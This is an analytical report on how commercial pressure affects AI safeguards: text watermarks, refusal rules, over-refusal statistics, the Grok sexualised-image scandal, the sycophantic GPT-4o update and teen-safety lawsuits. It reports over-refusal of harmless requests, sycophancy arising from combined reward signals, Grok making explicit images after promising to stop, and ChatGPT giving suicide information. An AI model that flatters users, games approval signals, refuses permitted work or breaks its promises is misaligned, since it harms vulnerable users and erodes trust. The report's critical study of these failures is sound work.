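The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-made text, images, sound and video in a way that machines can detect. California's law covers images, video and sound, but not text. Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the collective-action problem by requiring everyone to use watermarks, and he does not know why the law excludes text.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
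|---|---|---|
| EU: marks from systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| EU: marks from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| California: marks in images, video and sound | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

An earlier proposal would have made the European postponement longer, giving existing systems until 2 February 2027, according to the law firm CMS. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, explains that the final amendment gave them four months and did not change the date for new systems. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

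The law requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a watermark that disappears when someone rewords the text may still comply. A study for the European Commission (2026) described the existing techniques for text as promising but still needing work.

### What the companies did about text in 2026

Anthropic announced in August that its new models would watermark text to comply with EU law. It said it was applying the watermark worldwide because it did not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, adds that the watermark had no extra cost and was good for society. Anthropic could still change the arrangement, as it is evaluating other approaches.

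The announcement annoyed some customers. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber rejected any loss of clarity or quality for the sake of hidden clues. Aaronson answered that the model was already choosing its words at random, so a different source of randomness doesn't make the text worse. He is right about the text's average quality, and Google's test supports him. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a more practical problem, that a press officer who uses Claude only to translate or tidy a press release might mark it as AI-made. Anthropic says a light edit will probably leave too few marks to detect, but a translation will carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

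OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower plan. ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex would watermark text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, only business customers who build on OpenAI's models can use watermarks, and they have to switch them on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarks as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company wanted to learn from a regional launch first. This explanation is plausible, but the limited launch is also what one would expect from a company that still fears losing users wherever the law does not bind its rivals.

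| Company | Text | Images and other media | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in Gemini | SynthID in images, sound and video | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID, worldwide | Content Credentials on supported files | A public tool promised in August |
| OpenAI | textGrain, by default only in the EU | Content Credentials and SynthID | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

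InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta also labels AI-made images with C2PA metadata. But many image generators come from smaller developers with little reason to adopt such measures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

Outsiders still find it hard to confirm that a text contains a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) looked for one without access to Anthropic's detector, by asking Claude thousands of times to write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits in a consistent way. An established test found no such effect in ten set-ups. A redesigned test found a shift in Claude Fable's choices, but not in those of two older models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than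 for others, so the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. By November Anthropic listed the older models as marked too, and one of them now showed a similar shift, which makes a real watermark the most likely explanation.

### The cost of being detectable

Companies seem to keep watermarks that don't drive users away. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. There is good evidence that people cannot tell the watermarked text from ordinary output, and few people can use the detector. OpenAI labelled images years before it marked any text, and most people who make a picture with ChatGPT lose nothing if somebody can trace it. It waited to mark text until a law applied to its competitors as well.

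Other differences between text and images could explain part of this. Rewording a paragraph is easier than removing a good pixel watermark, and governments worried more about fake photographs and videos than about essays. Sora's paid exemption fits the commercial explanation better, because OpenAI was able to label video but let its highest-paying customers remove the visible mark.

Users who don't want to be caught using AI have no reason to fear a watermark until somebody can read it. Anthropic has promised a detector that anyone can use, while OpenAI says the risk of missed watermarks and false positives is too great to put its own detector on the public web. If Anthropic releases its detector before OpenAI does, a student outside the EU who wants to hide the use of AI will have a good reason to choose ChatGPT over Claude.

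## Refusal rules for sexual, political and hateful content

Customers notice a refusal immediately and can take the same request to another chatbot, so refusal rules face more direct commercial pressure than watermarks do. The rules also hinder people with good reasons for asking, which gives companies a real case for loosening some of them. In 2025 OpenAI relaxed its approach to controversial subjects, allowed users to generate pictures of public figures and announced that it would offer erotica. xAI went much further, and by January 2026 people were openly using its chatbot Grok to make images of strangers undressed.

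### From a written rule to a refusal

OpenAI sets out its refusal rules in the *Model Spec* (2025), a document of about sixty pages on how its models should behave. The February 2025 edition bans only one kind of content in every circumstance, sexual material involving minors. It largely prohibits detailed instructions for making weapons, and it allows erotica and gore only in suitable contexts, such as medicine or history.

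The written rules have no effect on a model until the company trains it on them. Human raters or other AI systems compare the model's answers with the rules, and the company adjusts the model to favour answers that fit. OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models the text of the rules, so a model can work through them before it answers. Training makes a refusal likely but not certain, and an oddly worded request can still get through.

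Companies add separate filters that can check both the request and the finished answer or image. A company can change a filter quickly, without retraining the model or editing its published rules, so outsiders who watch only the rules will miss some of the times it loosens its restrictions.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues gave several models 250 safe questions that sound alarming. One was how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the questions. Refusal rates can be far lower in ordinary use, because few people ask questions written to confuse a model. For example, Anthropic's classifiers against biological and chemical weapons raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points in an early test.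 But newer models can still refuse often, as Claude Fable did in Desyatirikov's watermark test.

A company can reduce over-refusal by making a filter more accurate or by weakening it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests on a sensitive subject are harmful.

| | Harmless requests refused, of 990 | Harmful requests refused, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 50 | 9 |
| Weaker filter | 20 | 6 |
| More accurate filter | 20 | 9 |

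Customers would notice the same improvement from either change. Telling the two apart requires counting the harmful requests that get through, and companies publish those counts much less often than they complain about over-refusal. The original filter also looks worse to customers than it is, because most of its refusals (50 of 59) are mistakes, as are most flags from OpenAI's GPT-2 detector.

### The Model Spec and the missing warnings

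OpenAI announced the new Model Spec on 12 February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. heise online's *Model Specs* reported that no idea was automatically off limits, but that ChatGPT still called the flat earth a conspiracy theory and could not give detailed instructions for a bomb.

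That week OpenAI also removed many of the warnings that told ChatGPT users they might be breaking its content policy. Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behaviour there, wanted fewer "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT*. OpenAI kept the warnings for some violations and said the change did not affect the model's answers, Mashable reported in *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasn't changed* (2025).

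If OpenAI was right about that, this was a very small loosening. It may have removed a slight deterrent, and people writing about sex or violence for ordinary reasons were no longer accused of wrongdoing. No one has measured any harm from it.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, suspected that the timing or framing of the new Model Spec involved some "trying to impress the new administration", though he admitted he had not read the document in full. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* quotes both Brundage and OpenAI's denial of a political motive. Mashable partly supports OpenAI, since the previous edition, published months before the 2024 election, contained the same sentence about intellectual freedom. President Trump's victory may still have affected how prominently the company promoted the idea. The suspected pressure was political, and there's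 no sign that a competitor prompted the change.

### Public figures and swastikas

OpenAI's older image generator, DALL-E 3, refused requests for pictures of named public figures. The generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025 accepted many such requests. Under the new policy, which Willison quotes, OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors, as well as erotic or hateful images of anyone. Adult public figures could opt out. OpenAI also began to allow hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral settings, if the picture did not praise an extremist cause.

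Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described this in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Her description fits the rule on symbols fairly well. A history teacher can now get an illustration that the old rule refused, and the filter is still supposed to stop propaganda. However, someone can request a neutral picture of a swastika and add a slogan afterwards, which no filter on the original request would catch. Jang gives reasons for the change but no counts of wrongly refused or wrongly allowed requests.

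The rule on public figures is mostly weaker. OpenAI permitted both satire and deception unless another rule applied, without finding a better way to tell them apart, and left it to the people depicted to object. A politician's office can do that, but someone who was briefly famous because of a news story may not know they can.

OpenAI gained a great deal of attention. The Australian university UTS (2025) cites the company's claim of a million new users in one hour and describes a flood of generated images of public figures, though it doesn't count them or measure any harm. The new generator was also much better at realistic pictures and legible text, so the looser rules can't account for all the new users. The Decoder suggested that xAI's looser rules might have put pressure on OpenAI. This is an inference, but OpenAI did advertise the change as an attraction, and Altman called the launch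 a new high-water mark for creative freedom.

### Erotica for adults

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would let age-verified adults generate erotica from December. After people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Two months earlier he had told Cleo Abram in an interview that OpenAI passed up some features that would increase use, such as a "sex bot avatar". An erotic avatar goes further than erotic text, but the remark shows that OpenAI understood the commercial appeal of sexual content before the announcement.

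OpenAI missed the December date for ChatGPT's adult mode and then postponed it again in favour of more urgent work, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In late March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that staff, investors and advisers had objected. OpenAI said it first wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). On 6 September there was no launch date and the existing limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

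The proposed rule could have been more accurate than the old one, since a general ban on erotica treats adults like children. But that would have depended on how well OpenAI could tell adults from children. The investors' objections suggest that commercial pressure can also work against loosening a rule. A company that sells to schools and large employers may lose more from a scandal than it could earn from erotica, while a smaller rival might judge the same risk worth taking.

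### The free-expression case

Erotica, satire and offensive opinions are lawful in most democracies, often because of long court cases. A few unelected companies now decide what a very large number of people can get help writing or drawing, and users whose requests are declined usually can't appeal. Jang thinks AI company employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, a point Willison (2025) found especially convincing.

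Blanket rules also tend to block people with legitimate purposes. A ban on depicting public figures stops cartoonists from drawing presidents, who don't need the protection. A filter that reacts to sexual words may block a nurse's leaflet or a survivor's account of an assault along with pornography. Anyone who wants a swastika for a threatening note can easily draw one by hand, so a rule against the symbol mainly inconveniences teachers and historians.

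Companies also have a reason to refuse too much. Newspapers report on harmful pictures and name the company behind the tool, but nobody hears about the joke or chapter that a refusal prevented. If a picture harms someone, the law can punish the person who made or published it, as it can when someone uses a camera or photo-editing software. Most people would be appalled by a word processor that blocked certain opinions.

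This argument is persuasive for material involving only consenting adults and invented characters, but much weaker when a picture shows a real person who never agreed to it. She has rights too, and a court case two years later is a poor remedy if software can make new pictures of her every few seconds. The abuse may also drive her off the website where it happens, limiting her own freedom to speak.

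### Grok before the scandal

xAI promoted Grok partly as a chatbot that refused less. The Guardian's *Grok doesn't reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that its first image tool lacked most of the safety measures usual in the industry. That was in August 2024, and The Columbian's *Elon Musk's Grok is a risky experiment in AI content moderation* describes the results, which included Kamala Harris in a bikini and Donald Duck using heroin. Posts about Grok peaked at 166,000 in a day, and the craze soon faded.

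In July 2025 xAI loosened Grok's rules on political speech, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, but there was no check on whether they were. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted the instruction and apologised, blaming outdated code.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is the best evidence on sexual content. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. They report that Musk wanted to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to it. In the same period, xAI asked staff to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual material. The company had previously told reviewers to skip such material so that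 Grok would not learn to make it, but had dropped that advice by summer 2025. One worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone.

xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and X's own safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. X normally found child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images. A newly generated picture is not in any database, so this method could not recognise it.

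### Eleven days of images

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could reply to a photograph with a short request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Researchers soon tried to count these pictures.

The New York Times (2026) estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, also included men and children and estimated about three million in eleven days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a looser test, whether a picture showed people in minimal clothing.

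| Analysis | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

The estimates differ partly because the definitions do, but all three are very high for a general-purpose tool. CCDH used AI to help examine 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok had made (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which does not account for mistakes about people's ages. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests and could not determine consent (Particle.news, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million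 Sexualized Images*). Some of the adults shown may have been editing pictures of themselves.

These numbers would show a serious failure even if they were ten times too high. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, the writer Ashley St. Clair said that Grok acknowledged she did not consent and promised to stop, then made more explicit pictures of her. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

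xAI meanwhile gained users. Average daily downloads of Grok from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and the app entered Apple's top ten. News coverage and Musk's promotion of a new model must account for some of this. Still, the evidence for a commercial cause is stronger than for any of OpenAI's changes to its refusal rules, because insiders and documents connect the loosening to a campaign for more usage. Musk's own taste for provocation probably mattered as well, and since he runs the company the two are hard to separate. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and blamed unexpected results on people hacking its prompts.

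### The limits xAI added

On 8 and 9 January, X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users. Critics said xAI was now charging for abuse. Payment makes an offender easier to trace, but it doesn't help a filter distinguish abuse from an ordinary edit. Days later, X announced it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that the Grok app would do the same. The Post found that Americans could still make such pictures in the app. The new rule therefore depended on the law where the user was, although the edit harms the woman in the picture just as much wherever the user lives.

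In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found these deepfakes still on Grok. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, told PBS that effective safeguards are difficult to build because users find creative ways around them. She is right, but xAI had not started with the safeguards its rivals already used.

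Regulators moved quickly to open cases and have been slow to finish them:

- Britain's communications regulator opened a case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October it narrowed the case to illegal content, and it had made no finding. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The law does not cover every chatbot, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains, so Ofcom is investigating the social network where the pictures appeared.
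- The European Commission opened its own investigation in January, and it was still pending on 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".
- A British member of parliament, Jess Asato, did not wait for either regulator. In July she asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

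The EU also changed its law. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems there without adequate safeguards against generating child abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the negotiations of early 2026, which suggests that the Grok scandal prompted it. The ban applies to xAI's rivals too. Enforcement is incomplete, however. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still reachable in the EU just after the ban began.

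### The rules that companies kept

OpenAI never extended creative freedom to child abuse material or biological weapons. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published two weeks after Altman's announcement about erotica, rules out any help with either.

In November 2026 OpenAI tightened its enforcement by introducing a tool that scores unfamiliar images for signs of abuse, including AI-made ones that a database of known images would miss (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). In partners' early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images than before and caught the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). If the partners' existing methods flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new tool would flag 520 and still find all 300. OpenAI reported both figures, which together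 show that the tool is more accurate. ChatGPT also now suspends users' accounts for 24 hours if they ask for such material.

Banning child abuse material loses a company almost no lawful business, because the material is illegal nearly everywhere. Large rivals have the same rule in their written policies, so neither complying with it nor being stricter makes much competitive difference.

A purely commercial explanation fits biological weapons less well, because filters like Fable 5's interfere with harmless questions from paying customers. Anthropic probably accepted this because its own safety framework required strong protections and because one failure could kill thousands of people, whereas allowing a rude cartoon of a senator carries no comparable risk.

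Specialists usually agree on whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so a company can test its filter for such answers and improve it. People disagree more about when refusing to produce political or hateful content is excessive. A company that loosens a rule on such content can therefore call the result more accurate, and outsiders have no agreed standard for checking that claim.

Grok shows that near-universal agreement is still not enough. Musk said it would refuse to produce anything illegal, which would include sexual images of children. But a tool that can undress adults has to estimate the age of everyone in the photographs. If people submit a million photographs, 1% of them show children, and the filter recognises 95% of those children, the tool would still undress 500 of them. A tool that refuses to undress any real person doesn't need to estimate ages, so the broader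 rule protects children better, though it also blocks some adults who only want to edit pictures of themselves.

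## Protections for children and people in distress

A safeguard can weaken without anyone deciding to drop it, if a company keeps choosing the version of its chatbot that people like or use most. Children and people in a mental health crisis are especially at risk, because an answer that pleases them may also harm them. OpenAI had to withdraw an update of this kind in April 2025. Over the next year, after lawsuits and news reports, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI (whose chatbots play characters) added protections for teenagers.

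### How a live test can miss harm

In a live test, often called an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its product to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. It compares how often each group clicks thumbs up, which answers people prefer and how much they use the product. If the new version does better, the company gives it to everyone and tests the next version against it.

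Such tests are very good at detecting small differences in approval. If 10,000 people rate each version, and 80% approve of the old one and 82% of the new one, the gap is 3.6 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to luck. But like the first stage of a staged release, these tests can miss rare harm. If the new version seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that it harms no one in a test group of 10,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The same rate of harm would affect 50,000 of them.

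Even if someone in the test group comes to harm, the company may not notice. That person may have clicked thumbs up, and the harm may come weeks after the test ends. Usage figures also do not show whether someone talks to a chatbot all night out of desperation or enthusiasm.

All of this could happen without competition, since any company wants people to like its product. Competition adds the risk of losing customers by holding back a version they prefer.

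### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

The flattery arose in the later stages of training, when OpenAI adjusts the model to favour answers that score well on several reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

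Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The two answers tie when approval counts for one third. If approval starts with no weight, two changes that each add 20 percentage points could therefore be harmless alone but reward flattery when combined.

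OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before release. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users in the live test liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they could miss harm to a lonely person who enjoys being agreed with.

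OpenAI therefore had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and live tests. OpenAI also admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

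The company corrected the mistake quickly. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It still had a working older model, and the fault was easy to see in screenshots that users posted and joked about.

OpenAI never changed its written rule against flattery, so in this case it failed to carry out a safeguard. The company gave users' approval as its reason for launching and did not mention rivals. The complaint that it put popularity ahead of safety is well supported here, but it is an inference that competition made it do so.

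Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some users. It also promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the live tests looked good. That last promise matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, since they don't normally learn when a tester objects.

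In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic and better at avoiding emotional reliance. Some users missed the older model's warmth and complained loudly, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

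In their *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, the parents later added a claim that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep people talking. TIME also quotes some of the rules.

| Date | Instruction on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood"; do not "change or quit the conversation"; do not encourage or enable self-harm |
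| February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations"; do not encourage or enable self-harm; the list of disallowed content does not include it |

The wording changed, so the main dispute is about why and what effect the change had. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the parents also claim Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 to compete with Google. That claim fits employees' accounts that the model's severe-risk tests lasted one week.

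The change of May 2024 has a reasonable argument behind it. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else, and crisis line workers are trained to keep callers talking. But those workers can also notice that a caller is getting worse and send help, and that safeguard is missing when a chatbot continues the conversation for months without involving another person.

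The 2024 instructions, which Edelson calls contradictory, are compatible in principle, since a chatbot can continue a conversation with someone and still refuse to discuss methods. Getting a model to do both reliably is hard, particularly if its training also rewards it for being agreeable. Replacing an automatic refusal with this harder task loosened the safeguard, and the new approach needed much better testing than the old rule did.

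The claim about February 2025 is weaker. The parents say OpenAI removed self-harm from its disallowed content. TIME describes the change differently, as the introduction of a new list that omitted self-harm while the ban on encouraging or enabling it remained elsewhere in the document. The parents also point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. However, his worsening state could explain that rise, and OpenAI may not yet have trained the model on the new text. (The flattering update came out two weeks after his death and cannot have contributed to it, though the parents say GPT-4o had been too agreeable since its launch.)

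OpenAI first responded with condolences and said it was reviewing the suit. After the parents added the claims about its rules, it declined to discuss specifics and said it continuously refined its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbade bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

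Those reminders don't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's own systems had classed 377 of the messages as self-harm content. If both figures are right, the company's software repeatedly detected the danger, but its safeguards failed to act on what it detected and the conversations continued.

Long use makes such failures more likely. If a model handles 99.9% of dangerous messages correctly, someone who sends 300 of them has a 26% chance of receiving at least one bad answer. This assumes the model is equally reliable throughout, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and promised to strengthen them there.

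The Raines asked for a jury trial, and other families have since sued too. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The transcripts are better evidence than the growing number of lawsuits, because they show how the model responded to people who were plainly in danger. A product with so many users will have some who die by suicide whatever it does, so the number of lawsuits does not prove that ChatGPT causes suicides.

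### Meta's rules on romantic talk

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comment on their attractiveness, according to Fortune (2025). Meta told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

Meta presumably used "inaccurate" to mean that the examples did not match its real policy. But Reuters reported that the document defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the chatbots. Chatbots learn from the guidelines their trainers use, even if the company's public policy is stricter.

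It's harder to say whether Meta had loosened anything, because it had never announced a rule that the document replaced. The Wall Street Journal, citing insiders, reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg pushed staff to relax the limits on chatbots because he did not want to miss out on them, as he felt Meta had with Snapchat and TikTok. Internal messages in a case brought by New Mexico reportedly suggest that he favoured a less restrictive approach and at first opposed parental controls. Meta disputes the state's account, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*. These reports suggest a commercial motive, but they concern the chatbots in general and don't show who approved the passage about children.

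Meta restored protections in stages. After the Reuters article, it promised to steer its chatbots away from sexual role-play with minors (*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*). In October, it announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with its AI characters (Ortutay, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, 2025). On 23 January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version with parental controls was ready (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026).

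Before the New Mexico case was due to go to trial in February, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the chatbots most likely to imitate a friend or partner. The timing suggests that the company wanted to remove an embarrassing product before a jury heard about it. Meta kept its teenage users, who could still use its general assistant, which had its own protections for them.

### Character.AI's age limit

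Character.AI gave up more of its business. Its users talk with invented characters, and long emotional conversations are a large part of the appeal. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

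On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. These users could still make videos and stories with its characters. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Lawsuits and the threat of legislation are both plausible causes of the change.

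The company said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had declared themselves under 18, so the direct loss would be at most about 2 million users. The loss to the business could be larger, because teenagers may use the service more than adults do and some had probably lied about their age, or smaller, because some teenagers could lie about their age to stay.

An age limit works only as well as the company can identify minors. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and software that guesses ages from behaviour flags 90% of them but also 5% of adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. A third of the people asked for proof of age would be adults, some of whom would leave rather than upload an identity card. The company could make the software less sensitive to annoy fewer adults, but it would then miss more minors. A live test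 could lead the company to weaken this setting too, because its figures would include the adults who leave but not the minors the software misses.

A ban takes these conversations away from teenagers who found comfort in them, and other teenagers will move to a service with fewer protections. These are real drawbacks, but they are a better argument for making rivals follow the same rule than for letting children keep using a product that its own developer no longer considers suitable for them.

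In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. They did not disclose the terms. Families may well have received compensation they needed, but no jury decided whether the product was defective, so other companies learned little about what the law requires of them.

Since 1 January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take measures against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law is less strict than Character.AI's age limit, since it still allows long emotional conversations with children, but it also applies to that company's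 competitors.

### The Meta settlement of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories over the safety of young people on Facebook and Instagram. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A federal judge approved the multistate settlement the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

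The states had accused Meta of designing its platforms to encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Social media has the same problem as live tests, in that the company measures how long people stay and this measurement doesn't capture the harm.

The settlement terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) cover daily time limits, night-time use, notifications, "like" counts and cosmetic-surgery filters, but not chatbots. Meta must also improve its methods of detecting minors and pay for an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Better age checks could help Meta keep teenagers away from its AI characters, but the settlement is not why Meta suspended the characters.

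Some of the terms depend on competitors:

| Term | At first | If other platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Maximum payment | About $11.8 billion | $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limits. According to PBS, the extra payment of about $5.3 billion is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay the same amount.

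This works in the opposite direction to OpenAI's competitor clause, because Meta must strengthen its safeguards if rivals become more careful. If they don't, Meta keeps the two-hour limit. The states seem to have accepted that teenagers limited to an hour on Instagram might spend the rest of the evening on TikTok. But YouTube and TikTok gain nothing by voluntarily becoming more careful, so the stricter terms probably depend on further lawsuits or laws.

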